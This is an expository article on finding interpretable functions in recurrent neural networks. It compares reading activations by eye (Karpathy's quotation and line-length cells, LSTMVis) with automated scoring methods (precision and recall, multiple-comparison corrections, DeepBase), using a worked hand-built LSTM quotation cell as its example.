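# Finding interpretable functions in recurrent neural networks: automated methods and hand search

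## Recurrent networks and what it means for a unit to have a function

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one element at a time and carries a fixed-size vector of numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. Speech recognisers, translation systems and language models used this design until transformers mostly replaced it. Training adjusts the network's weights to improve its outputs, but nobody specifies what the numbers in the hidden state should represent. Some of them still have recognisable functions. For example, one may be high inside quotation marks and low elsewhere, while another may fall steadily over the course of a line.

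Researchers look for interpretable functions in two broad ways. They read through activations by eye for a behaviour they already have in mind, or they run a procedure that searches, decomposes or rewrites the network with little manual inspection. Comparing the two requires some idea of how a recurrent network stores information and what it means to say that part of a network "tracks quotation".

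### Predicting the next character

Language models that work on single characters are convenient to study because a reader can lay the activations over the text. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained such models on *War and Peace* and on the Linux kernel source code to predict each character from the ones before it. For a text with K distinct characters (87 in the novel), the input at step t is a vector xₜ of K numbers, with a one in the current character's place and zeros elsewhere. The network multiplies its hidden state hₜ by a learned output matrix to get K scores. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of all K exponentials. Training lowers the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the character that came next.

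A quotation mark is likely after the comma in *"No,* but unlikely after the comma in *However,* so a network that tracks whether a quotation is open can predict better than one that does not, even though this objective includes nothing specific to quotation.

The simplest recurrent network updates its state by

hₜ = tanh(Wₓxₜ + Wₕhₜ₋₁ + b)

For a state of n numbers, Wₓ is a learned n × K matrix, Wₕ is a learned n × n matrix and b is a vector of n learned constants called biases. The function tanh maps each coordinate separately into the range from −1 to 1. The weights are the same at every step. Each update rewrites the whole state, so a value that must last for hundreds of characters has to be preserved through hundreds of matrix multiplications and applications of tanh. The training signal travels back through the same steps and tends to vanish or explode.

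The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second vector, the cell state cₜ, and learned gates that control it. Write z for xₜ and hₜ₋₁ joined end to end. One step of an LSTM computes

i = σ(W₁z + b₁),  f = σ(W₂z + b₂),  o = σ(W₃z + b₃),  g = tanh(W₄z + b₄)

cₜ = f ⊙ cₜ₋₁ + i ⊙ g,  hₜ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ)

Here W₁ to W₄ are learned matrices and b₁ to b₄ are learned biases. The sigmoid function σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ) gives a number between 0 and 1, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors coordinate by coordinate. The forget gate f sets how much of the old cell value is kept, and the input gate i sets how much of the candidate value g is added. The output gate o sets how much of the cell value appears in the hidden state, and the rest of the network receives only the hidden state. Each memory cell has its own gate values at each step. In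 a network with several layers, the hidden state of one layer is the input xₜ to the layer above.

When f is near 1 and i is near 0, a cell keeps its value almost unchanged, whatever the other cells do. The training signal travels backwards through the cell's successive values, and each step multiplies it by f.

### A quotation cell built by hand

Karpathy and colleagues call writing down weights for a cell that tracks quoted strings "a simple exercise". It is worth doing in full because we can then compare cells found in trained networks with one whose weights are all known.

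The example assumes straight quotation marks, the typewriter kind, where one character both opens and closes. Let the cell start at c = −1, meaning "outside". Let q be 1 when the current character is a quotation mark and 0 otherwise, and let h be the cell's own previous output. Choose the weights so that

f = σ(10 − 20q),  i = σ(−10 + 20q),  o = σ(10),  g = tanh(−10h)

On an ordinary character, f is 0.99995 and i is 0.00005, and on a quotation mark the two values swap. The output gate is always 0.99995. With these values rounded to 1 and 0, the cell processes the string *Say "we"!* as follows.

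| Character | f | i | g | c afterwards | h afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | | | | −1 | −0.76 |
| S, a, y, space | 1 | 0 | no effect | −1 | −0.76 |
| " | 0 | 1 | tanh(7.6) ≈ 1 | 1 | 0.76 |
| w, e | 1 | 0 | no effect | 1 | 0.76 |
| " | 0 | 1 | tanh(−7.6) ≈ −1 | −1 | −0.76 |
| ! | 1 | 0 | no effect | −1 | −0.76 |

At each quotation mark, the forget gate erases the old value and the input gate adds the candidate, which has the opposite sign. The factor of 10 restores the size by scaling ±0.76 to ±7.6, whose tanh is almost exactly ±1. The cell switches on at the opening mark and off at the closing mark, so labels that counted the closing mark as part of the quotation would differ from the cell's state at that character.

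Strictly, the cell computes whether the number of quotation marks so far is odd. This matches whether the text is inside a quotation only while the marks balance. An inch sign or an unclosed quotation leaves the cell wrong until the next stray mark. The printers' convention of opening every paragraph of a long speech with a mark and closing only the last has the same effect. Text with balanced marks can't be used to tell whether a cell tracks quotations or only whether the count is odd.

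The forget gate f determines how long the cell retains its value. After n ordinary characters, a fraction fⁿ remains. A cell in one of Karpathy and colleagues' trained networks bridged a quotation of roughly 230 characters. Over that length, about 99% of the value remains with f = 0.99995, and about 10% with f = 0.99. The value halves every 13,900 characters or so in the first case and every 69 in the second. At 10% the sign is still correct, and the closing quotation mark would flip the cell to about −0.76. After 500 characters at f = 0.99, less than 1% remains and the closing mark sets the cell to only −0.07, so the memory is effectively lost. A difference of about 0.01 in the forget gate, too small to see on most plots, can therefore determine whether a cell can track a long quotation.

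Because a sigmoid never reaches zero, the input gate also leaks. Inside a quotation, it adds about −0.00005 to the cell per character, which lowers the cell's value by roughly one further percentage point over 230 characters.

### Recurrent layers in current models

State-space models keep a recurrent state but simplify how it is updated. In *Mamba*, Gu and Dao (2023) use hₜ = Ahₜ₋₁ + Bxₜ, where A sets how much of the old state remains and B sets what the new input adds. Both depend on the current input, much as LSTM gates do, but neither depends on the previous state, so the model can be trained on a whole sequence in parallel. *Beyond State Capacity* (2026) describes the gate that controls the update much like a forget gate, in that a high value nearly resets the state in favour of the new input and a low value preserves it.

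Recurrent layers matter again because their state stays the same size however long the text grows. Attention, the core operation of a transformer, stores an entry for every earlier token (a word or piece of a word). Hybrid models therefore mix many recurrent layers with a few attention layers. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that its hybrid beat a full-attention model trained on the same recipe, cut the stored entries by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind that work, has since scaled the design up. Its open-weight Kimi K3 has 93 layers, of which 69 are recurrent. According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, its successor K3.1 Pro, whose weights have been public since November 2026, keeps all 69. The state in these layers is a matrix. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026),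 a report on another hybrid that uses the same kind of layer, explains that each row of the matrix has its own rate of forgetting.

The hand-built cell does not carry over to all of these architectures. Its forget gate lies between 0 and 1 and cannot reverse a sign, so the reversal has to go through g, which depends on the previous output. Mamba's update has no term like this. Grazzi, Siems and colleagues (2024) proved in *Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* that linear recurrent layers of this kind, at finite precision, cannot tell odd counts from even ones at arbitrary length if their transition matrices have only non-negative real eigenvalues (the factors by which a matrix stretches its characteristic directions). Allowing the factor −1 solves the problem, since the state can then change sign at each mark. When they trained models on sequences of up to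 40 symbols and tested them on lengths from 40 to 256, extending the range of eigenvalues from [0, 1] to [−1, 1] raised accuracy from chance to perfect. Curly quotation marks avoid the problem because the opening mark can set the state and the closing mark can reset it, whatever the state was before. Keeping track of quotation can therefore need different mechanisms depending on the typography, even if it looks like the same function to a reader.

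### Four claims about one unit

Suppose someone finds a unit in a trained network whose activation is high inside quotations and low outside them, and says that the unit tracks quotation. This claim may mean that the unit's activation correlates with quotation, that the unit responds only to quotation, that the network uses the unit, or that the unit is the whole mechanism by which the network handles quotation. Evidence for one of these meanings may not support another.

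A unit's activity can correlate with a feature of the text that the unit does not track. For example, dialogue in a novel contains more present-tense verbs than the narration around it, and more *I* and *you*. A unit that responded to those words would be highly active inside quotations even if it did not detect quotation marks. Distinguishing the two explanations requires text where those words are common outside quotations or rare inside them, such as first-person narration or a quoted passage of description.

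A unit that responds only to quotation must be inactive on all other text, which is a lot to check. In program code, for example, a unit that is active inside both strings and comments correlates well with strings. An investigator who looks only at passages chosen for their strings will not see that the unit also responds to comments.

Activations alone cannot show whether the network uses the unit. If we set to zero every weight that carries the hand-built cell's output to other parts of the network, its trace over *Say "we"!* stays exactly as in the table, but it has no effect on any prediction. To find out whether the network uses a unit, we have to change the unit's value and see whether the output changes.

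Even then the result can mislead. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) gave hybrid models a short dictionary of pairs such as *mango=wood* and asked for the value of one key. In Qwen3.5-9B they silenced the block of three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that looks up the answer. The share of that layer's attention on the correct entry fell from 0.83 to 0.06, but accuracy stayed at 1.00 because later attention layers recovered the answer. When they instead replaced the block's output at the final position with its output from a prompt that asked about a different key, the model answered the other prompt's question in 99% of cases. So the network uses the block but can compensate when it is silenced. Silencing the earliest recurrent block destroyed retrieval, but replacing its output at the final position in the same way did not redirect the model's answer,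 so that block supplies something retrieval needs without determining which entry the model retrieves.

The claim that a unit is the whole mechanism needs a stricter test. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use a pair of measures that apply to any candidate set of units C. Let m be a score for the behaviour, for example how strongly the model prefers the right next token to a wrong one. Write m(M) for the intact model's score, m(C) for the score when every unit outside C is fixed at its average value, m(not C) for the score when only the units in C are fixed that way, and m(∅) for the score when all of them are. Then

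faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(not C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

A perfect account has faithfulness 1, because C alone reproduces the behaviour, and completeness 0, because nothing outside C does. If a network had two identical copies of the quotation cell, either of which was enough to drive its predictions, one copy on its own could score well on faithfulness but would fail on completeness, because the other copy would still drive the predictions. On a test of subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a transformer, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 neurons to come close to perfect on both measures, which is a tiny part of the model but far more than a single unit.

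The four claims cannot be ranked so that each implies the ones below it. A network may use a unit for both quotation and indentation, so that the unit matters to quotation without being specific to it. A unit can also be specific to quotation but have no effect on the output.

### Units, directions and features

So far "unit" has meant one coordinate of the hidden state or the cell state. A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation, that the network represents, such as being inside a quotation or the number of characters since the last line break. A feature may not have its own unit and may instead lie along a direction, which is a weighted combination of units, such as 0.6 times one unit plus 0.8 times another.

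The structure of an LSTM gives some reason to look at single units first. Its gates act on each cell separately, so a value held in one cell decays at one rate, while a value spread over two cells with different forget gates shifts in its proportions over time. Researchers call a set of coordinates, or basis, privileged when the architecture favours it in this way. Arora and colleagues suggest that a privileged basis probably explains a large effect in transformers. They needed about a hundredth as many units to account for a model's behaviour when they used activations taken straight after a coordinate-by-coordinate operation as when they used the output of the same layer after a matrix had mixed those activations. A privileged basis encourages features to line up with units but does not force them to.

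A polysemantic unit responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, which *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes* (Klindt, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) defines as linearly representing more concepts than a system has neurons. For example, two units can represent three features using the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The state is the sum of the directions of the features present, and each feature is measured by multiplying the state by its direction, coordinate by coordinate, and adding the results. If only the first feature is present, the readings are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so ignoring negative readings gives the right answer. If the first two are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both come through at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel,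 and the state is the same as when none is. The scheme is therefore useful when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. But it makes the units harder for an investigator to interpret, because the first responds to all three features and the second to two of them.

*Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes the two terms. Polysemanticity is an observed property of units, and superposition is one possible cause of it. Suppose two units hold two features, along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both units respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because there are no more features than units and the directions are at right angles, so each feature can be read off without interference. An investigator who looked only at single units would see the same mixed responses with or without superposition.

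### Starting from a behaviour, starting from the network

In a hand search, a person starts with a behaviour, such as keeping track of quotation, and looks through unit activations by eye for ones that match it. In automated discovery, a procedure does most of the inspection. The most fully automated methods search for a network's functions without a list of behaviours to check. Sparse autoencoders, for example, learn a large dictionary of candidate features from activations alone.

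However, both automated and manual searches can start from a chosen feature or behaviour, or from the network itself. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to predict, from the activations of at most k neurons, whether the input contains a named feature. They varied k to see how widely the feature is spread across neurons. The search is automatic, but it can find only features that someone has already named and labelled. A person can also examine a network's units one by one, with no behaviour in mind, and consider what each might be doing. This search is slow and manual, but it starts from the network.

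The starting point affects which mistakes are likely. Someone who checks 512 cells against one behaviour on a few pages of text will probably find a cell that matches fairly well by accident, particularly because many cells change slowly and quotations come in long runs. A search that finds nothing is also hard to interpret, since the network may lack the feature or may represent it along a direction that can't be seen in any single unit. Starting from the network removes the need to guess in advance and can turn up functions that nobody would have looked for. But it returns candidates without names, sometimes thousands of them, and a person or a program still has to work out what each one does and which of the four claims it supports.

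## Reading activations by eye

In the simplest hand search, a person prints a passage of text, colours each character by one cell's value at that point, and looks for a match between the colours and the text. Karpathy and colleagues did this with networks trained on *War and Peace* (3.26 million characters) and the Linux source code (6.2 million). They trained LSTMs, simple recurrent networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs), which have gates but no separate cell state. They varied the size of each type and used one, two or three layers, then looked through the cells of the best LSTM for each text.

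### Cells that follow quotations and line length

The colours run from red (tanh(c) = −1) to blue (tanh(c) = +1). One cell switches on inside quotations. Another starts each line at a high value and falls slowly until the next line break. In the kernel code, some cells switch on inside the brackets after an *if*, or inside strings and comments, and one becomes more active as the indentation gets deeper.

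The timing of the colours helps show what a cell responds to. According to notes on a 2016 Stanford lecture by Karpathy, CS231n's *RNNs & LSTMs*, the quotation cell turns on when the network reads a quotation mark and stays on until the quotation closes. A cell that responded to words common in dialogue, such as *I* and *you*, would turn on a few words into a speech and vary within it, so a reader can rule out that explanation from a single page.

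The colours do not show how a cell works, however. The line-length cell could produce its slow fall in at least two ways. Its forget gate could stay at 0.98 with nothing added, so that the cell loses 2% of its value at each character. A cell that starts the line at 1 would then have 24% left after 70 characters. Alternatively, the forget gate could stay at 1 while the input gate lets in a small negative amount, so that the cell loses the same quantity each time. Both would look like a gradual fade on the page, so distinguishing them requires the gate values. They also differ in precision. Under the first mechanism, one character changes the value by 0.02 near the start of a line but by only 0.006 near column 60. The count would therefore be least precise near the end of the line, where the network uses it to predict the break.

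Colouring by tanh(c) also leaves out the output gate, so it can overstate how much of a cell's value the rest of the network receives.

### A quotation longer than the training window

The hand-built cell shows that an LSTM can track quotations in principle. Karpathy and colleagues point out that training might still fail to find such a solution and that, to their knowledge, nobody had demonstrated one in a network trained on real text.

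One reason for doubt was that, to limit computation, they trained the networks by sending the training signal back through only 100 steps. The quotation cell nevertheless held its value for about 230 characters, even though a bad prediction at the end of a quotation that long could not directly adjust what the network did at the opening mark.

Karpathy and colleagues hypothesise that such cells first develop on patterns shorter than 100 characters and then generalise to longer ones. This is plausible because the network uses the same weights at every step. A forget gate that keeps 90% of a cell's value over 100 characters keeps 78% over 230. If this is right, the cell's value should fade gradually as quotations get longer, with no sudden failure at 100 characters. Plotting the value against quotation length would test this. They describe their cells as reliable over long quotations and comments,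 but they illustrate this with chosen passages and give no error rate.

Two years earlier, Hermans and Schrauwen had reported a similar effect for brackets in *Training and Analyzing Deep Recurrent Neural Networks* (2013). They stacked simple tanh networks in five layers and trained them on 250-character sequences from Wikipedia. One network kept the probability of a closing bracket raised throughout a 296-character parenthesis. Each layer of this network connected directly to the output, so they could plot each layer's contribution separately. The top layer raised the score for a closing bracket throughout the parenthesis and lowered it immediately afterwards. They concluded that the network had learned an "attractor-like state", which it tends to stay in after entering, rather than memorising parentheses of different lengths.

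This work traces the function only to a layer, but it also reports where the function fails. The network stopped tracking an open bracket at a full stop, although the points in abbreviations such as *e.g.* did not have this effect. It did not track brackets that opened a sentence, and it could not handle nested brackets. These failures suggest that the function is closer to recording that a bracket has opened within the current sentence than to tracking brackets in general. A plot of the 296-character success alone would suggest the more general function.

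Hermans and Schrauwen also measured how often their networks failed at closing brackets. In each of 2,000 runs per network, they gave the network 100 characters of text ending in an opening bracket and let it continue the text. A run failed if the network opened a second bracket or produced no closing one within 500 characters. The failure rate was 12% for the network whose layers all fed the output, 16% for a version in which only the top layer did, and 28% for an ordinary single-layer network.

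### Statistics for all the cells and all the test text

Karpathy and colleagues ran two further analyses that do not depend on chosen passages. In one, they counted how often each gate was below 0.1 or above 0.9 on the test text. Several forget gates were above 0.9 almost all the time, which makes their cells close to integrators, which add up their inputs and keep the total. No forget gate was consistently below 0.1, so no cell consistently discarded its previous value. No output gate was consistently above 0.9 or below 0.1. Gates in the first layer were in these ranges much less often than gates in the other layers, and Karpathy and colleagues could not explain why.

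These counts cover every cell, so the choice of examples cannot distort them. They show that the network has long-lived memory of the kind a quotation cell needs, but not what that memory holds. The plots also cannot distinguish a memory that lasts for a word from one that lasts for a long quotation, because the 0.9 cut-off is too low. A forget gate fixed at 0.91 is above the cut-off at every character, yet its cell loses half its value about every seven characters.

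The other analysis compared the networks with a 20-gram model, which predicts each character from the 20 before it by counting strings in the training text, using shorter strings when the long ones are rare. On *War and Peace*, the best recurrent network, a three-layer GRU, reached a loss of 1.077, against 1.195 for the 20-gram model. The best LSTM, the type of network with the coloured cells, scored 1.082. On the Linux code, the best recurrent network reached 0.84, against 0.889 for the 20-gram model. Since the loss is the average of −log p, the best networks gave the correct character a typical (geometric mean) probability of 34% on the novel and 43% on the code, compared with 30% and 41% for the 20-gram model.

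The 20-gram model took up 3 gigabytes and the largest network 11 megabytes, so the networks did not gain their advantage by storing more text. It is harder to tell from the averages whether they gained it through longer memory. On the novel, the n-gram model did about as well with 7 characters of context as with 20, presumably because most longer strings occur too rarely to be useful. A network could therefore beat it without longer memory, by generalising better over short strings.

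The results for individual characters are more informative. On the novel, the LSTM was clearly better at predicting the line break, which comes about every 70 characters. On the kernel code, it was much better at predicting whitespace and brackets. Karpathy and colleagues also sorted closing curly braces by their distance from the matching opening brace. Within 20 characters, the LSTM was only slightly better than the 20-gram model. Beyond that, the 20-gram model's average probability stayed roughly flat because the opening brace was outside its context. The LSTM's advantage grew until the distance reached about 60 characters, then slowly shrank.

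The network as a whole carries information about line position and open braces over long distances, and the coloured text shows single cells that could carry some of it. Neither result shows that the network uses those cells. Karpathy and colleagues write that the line-length cell "seems particularly well-tuned" for predicting line breaks, but the network may rely on another cell or on many together.

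Their study of errors also suggests that long-range structure, such as quotations and line length, is a small part of what these networks learn, even though the cells that track it are easy to notice. They counted an error whenever the network gave the correct character a probability below 0.5. The best LSTM had 26 times as many parameters as the smallest and made about 44,000 fewer errors on the novel's test text. About 36,000 of those were errors that a counting model with at most nine characters of context could have avoided, so most of the larger network's gain was in predicting local patterns.

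### What share of the cells had a readable function

The 2015 paper shows a handful of cells and does not say how many its authors examined. In a blog post that year, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Karpathy estimated that about 5% of the cells had learned something interesting and interpretable. The CS231n notes give the same figure and describe the method, which was to go through the cells manually. Most of them looked random.

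In a network with three layers of 512 cells, the size Karpathy used for Shakespeare, 5% would be about 77 cells. The estimate had no stated criterion for which cells counted as interpretable, and nobody reported whether a second reader would have picked the same cells.

Karpathy called many of his conclusions "slightly hand-wavy" because the hidden state is very large and mostly spreads information over many units. He picked out four neurons from a Wikipedia model that he found interesting and said that many others were not. One was active inside web addresses, and another inside the double square brackets that mark a link. A third changed steadily across such a link, and a fourth switched off after the first *w* of *www*. The link neuron switches on only after the second bracket, so something else must register the first. Karpathy supposed that a different neuron did this, but mechanisms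 with a missing part like this one can't be completed by viewing one cell at a time, because the display doesn't show where to find the other part.

The 5% figure may be too low, because nearly all the functions on the list correspond to something visible on the page, such as punctuation, indentation or the end of a line. If a cell tracked whether the subject of the sentence was plural, someone looking for brackets would see its colour change at places that meant little to them and would class it as random. The figure could instead be too high if some of the matches are accidental.

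The work also grows with the network. At one minute per cell, checking all 1,536 cells of the Shakespeare-sized network on a single passage would take nearly 26 hours. Retraining from different random weights would put the functions in different cells, so the search would have to start again. Newer recurrent layers that keep a matrix as their state would take even longer to search, because a single 128-by-128 matrix has 16,384 entries.

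### LSTMVis and searching by a pattern of states

*LSTMVis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2016) automated part of the search. Its interactive tool starts from a phrase and works with sets of "states", the paper's term for single coordinates of the hidden or cell state.

The tool plots every state as a line over the words of a passage. The user selects a span, such as *a little prince*, and sets a threshold. The tool keeps the states that are at or above the threshold on every word of the span, so raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.6 leaves fewer of them. The user can also require states to be below the threshold on the word before the span, which removes those that were already active, or on the word after, which removes those that stay active. Applying both requirements leaves only the states that become active at the start of the phrase and stop at its end.

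Next, the tool searches the dataset for other spans with a similar set of active states. It ranks them by how many of the selected states are active throughout, and breaks ties in favour of spans where fewer other states are active. If the user's phrase selected states 3, 17 and 42, a span with exactly those three would come first, then one with 3, 17, 42 and 50, then one with only 3 and 17. The top 50 spans appear in a grid, alongside annotations such as parts of speech.

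In an LSTM trained on *Wall Street Journal* text, selecting *a very marked improvement* returned only noun phrases, which varied in length and opening words. Selecting *has invited* returned verb phrases. The ranking does not use grammar, so the shared grammar must come from the states. This improves on colouring a chosen passage because users see text they did not pick and may find that their first idea was wrong.

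Strobelt and colleagues say that the tool cannot confirm or reject a hypothesis. To follow up the result, they worked outside the tool and computed the active states for every multi-word noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated part of the corpus. When they projected these sets of states onto two dimensions, the noun phrases separated from the verb phrases. Unlike a list of the 50 best matches, this check includes the phrases that match badly. Diagnostic classifiers and the DeepBase system later turned checks of this sort into scores.

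The user still has to think of a phrase worth selecting. Strobelt and colleagues also found networks with more than 500 states hard to analyse as a whole. They tried reducing the number of states automatically but decided against it because the results lost their direct connection to the data and became harder to interpret.

Strobelt and colleagues also report that single states with a clear meaning were rare in text and biological data. The exceptions they name are states for quotes, brackets and commas, which are similar to those on Karpathy's list. This agreement is some evidence that these cells are real, though both groups looked for things that are easy to see. In a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs, single states were more often meaningful. Some switched on at the start of a standard progression and stayed on until it resolved. Strobelt and colleagues connect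 this with the music's more regular long-term structure.

### When the top examples mislead

Another common way to interpret a unit is to list the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they share. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) tested this on BERT, an early transformer from Google. The paper ranked sentences by individual coordinates of the final-layer vector that BERT produces for each sentence.

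The top sentences for neuron 221 would have supported a different confident label in each of three sources. Among questions from Quora, they were questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia, they described historical events and opened with a date. In novels, they described people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

To see how common this was, pairs of annotators looked at sets of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a neuron, the top sentences for a random direction in the same space, or sentences drawn at random. The annotators knew which dataset each set came from, but not how its sentences had been selected.

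| Source of the ten sentences | Both annotators found a pattern | Neither did | They disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron (25 sets) | 80% | 12% | 8% |
| Random direction (33 sets) | 82% | 0% | 18% |
| Random sentences (29 sets) | 14% | 48% | 38% |

Random directions produced patterns as often as neurons did, so a coherent list of top examples is no evidence that a neuron is special. The patterns also changed with the text, with each neuron having an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across four datasets. At least one annotator saw a pattern in 15 of the 29 random sets (bottom row), which is a caution for any search by a single reader.

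Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute most of the effect to the geometry of BERT's activation space. Each dataset occupies its own region, and sentences close together tend to be about similar things. The top ten sentences in any direction come from one edge of a dataset's region, so they often resemble each other, but a different dataset gives a different group of neighbouring sentences. Some directions did keep a consistent meaning across datasets. For 1.9% of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less frequent as activation rose in all four datasets, compared with 23% to 30% within a single dataset.

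Coloured text is less prone to this illusion because it shows where a cell is inactive as well as where it is active. Each of Karpathy's networks also learned from a single source, so a claim about quotations in *War and Peace* can be tested on other chapters of the novel and doesn't need testing on unrelated text such as Quora questions. The range of passages tested matters much more for a model trained on text of all kinds.

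Later researchers have tried to reduce the problem by drawing examples from mixed text. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) took its top examples from the Pile, a collection of many smaller datasets, and each group of examples came from at least two of them. According to the paper, the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its highest activations in only one kind of text.

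Top examples also leave out the cases where a unit should have responded and didn't, and mixed text does not solve this problem. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often this happens with features that sparse autoencoders learned from a transformer. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a feature, asked it for 10 similar ones, and counted how many of the new passages also activated the feature. Most features did well. But of 1,347 features that an automated test had rated highly interpretable, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 of those responded to a fifth or fewer.

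The new passages might have been poor imitations. To check, Tian and colleagues mixed 62 passages that had failed to activate their feature with genuine examples and unrelated text, and asked people to rate them without knowing which was which. The raters judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the feature's own examples, compared with 83% of the genuine ones. So a feature's top examples can look entirely consistent even though the feature fails to activate on much other text that fits the same pattern. A quotation cell chosen from pages where it works could likewise miss many quotations elsewhere.

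### What one good example can establish

One reply to these objections is that Karpathy and colleagues set out to verify that interpretable cells "do in fact exist" in networks trained on real text. One clear example is enough to show that, even though they picked the clearest cells and most of the others looked random. The BERT results also weaken this claim less than they first appear to, because it is much easier to find a theme in ten sentences than a cell that switches on and off with the quotation marks.

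This defence works for the claim they made, provided the cell does what it appears to do. A few coloured passages leave some doubt about that, since a cell that flips at every quotation mark looks the same on them as one that tracks quotations. The defence does not cover the 5% estimate, the reliability of the cells, or whether other networks have similar ones. Those are claims about frequency, so testing them requires someone to predict where the cell should be active and then compare every cell's activity with that prediction, including on passages where the two disagree.

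## Scoring units against labels and hypotheses

To search every unit automatically, a researcher first labels each character in the text for the behaviour of interest, such as 1 inside a quotation and 0 outside it. A program then compares each unit's activations with the labels. The labels still depend on human judgement, but the comparison covers all the units and all the text, including the places where a unit should have been active and wasn't.

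### Scoring one unit

A unit "fires" on a character when its activation is above some threshold. Suppose a passage from a novel has 1,000 characters, 100 of them inside quotations, and one unit fires on 120 characters, 90 of them inside quotations.

| | Inside a quotation | Outside | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit fires | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| Unit does not fire | 10 | 870 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

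Precision, the share of the unit's firing that falls inside quotations, is 90/120, or 75%. Recall, the share of quoted characters on which it fires, is 90/100, or 90%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which gives 0.82. Accuracy, the share of all characters where the unit and the label agree, is 96%. This overstates the unit's performance, because always answering "outside" would be right 90% of the time with a recall of zero.

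Two other measures are common. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of characters where the unit fires and the label is 1, divided by the number where the unit fires, the label is 1, or both. For this unit, it is 90/130, or 0.69. The correlation between firing and the label is 0.80, and researchers can also correlate the raw activations with the label, which requires no threshold. The same unit scores from 0.69 to 0.96 depending on the measure, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which measure produced it.

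None of these numbers shows where the errors fall. The ten missed characters could be the first character of ten different quotations, in which case the unit only switches on slightly late, or they could be one short quotation that the unit missed completely. Someone has to look at the errors to find out which.

### Thousands of comparisons

Scoring each of a network's 128 units against each of 100 hypotheses produces 12,800 scores. If a researcher keeps every score high enough to arise by chance only 1% of the time, about 128 scores will pass even if no unit is related to any hypothesis.

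In real text the number is much higher, because neighbouring characters are correlated. For 1,000 independent characters, the 1% cut-off for a correlation is about 0.08 in either direction. But suppose that each value correlates at 0.95 with the next one, both in the unit and in the label. By a standard approximation, the text is then worth only

1,000 × (1 − 0.95²) / (1 + 0.95²) ≈ 51

independent characters. Chance correlations of 0.14 become ordinary, and more than half of all unrelated pairs pass the cut-off. The researcher would have about 7,000 false discoveries instead of 128. The assumption of 0.95 is not extreme. If quotations average 50 characters and the gaps between them 450, the label's own figure is about 0.98.

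One way to check whether a high score is due to chance is to slide the labels along the text by a random distance and score the units again. This keeps the long runs in both the labels and the activations but destroys any real match between them, so the best scores from many shifts show how high a score can get by chance. Another way is to choose the best units on some chapters and report their scores on others. The text must be split by chapter or whole passage, because a random split of characters would put neighboring characters, which have nearly the same activations and labels, on both sides.

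Scoring units on held-out text removes matches that arose by chance, but not those caused by a confound. For example, a unit that responds to *I* and *you* would match quotations just as well in the held-out chapters, because those words often appear in dialogue.

### From decision trees to queries

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez (2016) made an early attempt to replace visual inspection with a procedure in *Increasing the Interpretability of Recurrent Neural Networks Using Hidden Markov Models*. They credited Karpathy and colleagues with showing that around 10% of memory dimensions were interpretable by eye, which is twice Karpathy's own estimate. They called their method "somewhat more systematic". They fitted a decision tree to predict the value of a single hidden state dimension through a sequence of questions about the preceding characters. The fitting procedure picks the questions, so nobody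 has to guess beforehand that a dimension follows comments or indentation.

Krakovna and Doshi-Velez trained a small LSTM with ten state dimensions on Linux code, alongside a hidden Markov model, and used decision trees to predict each dimension from nearby characters. The dimensions mostly tracked comment characters, which they took as a sign that the network spreads this information over several units. They gave no figure for how well the trees predicted the dimensions, so it's unclear whether comments explain most of a dimension's behaviour or only the most obvious part. The method also suits some functions better than others, because a tree given only the last few characters can detect the start of a comment but not a quotation that opened 200 characters earlier.

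Sellam, Lin and colleagues (2018) built *DeepBase*, a general database-style system for scoring units. They had found that published analyses of this kind each relied on hundreds or thousands of lines of custom code, although most did the same thing. The user supplies a network, a test text, a measure of similarity and a list of hypothesis functions, and DeepBase returns an affinity score for each pair of unit and hypothesis. A hypothesis function returns one number per character. For the database query *SELECT 1 FROM a*, for example, the hypothesis "inside the keyword SELECT" returns six ones followed by zeros.

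A hypothesis function can return numbers other than ones and zeros, and it can keep state from one character to the next. It could return the position in the line, the state of a finite automaton, or the size of a parser's stack at that point. Grammars are a convenient source of hypotheses because each rule gives two. One is active throughout the text that the rule covers, and the other is active only at the first and last characters of that text. Scoring a unit against both can distinguish a unit that stays on inside brackets from one that responds to the brackets themselves.

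Sellam and colleagues also proposed an extension to the database language SQL that would let users describe the units they want and leave the computation to the system. One of their example queries selects, for each stage of training, every first-layer unit whose correlation with a keyword hypothesis exceeds 0.8.

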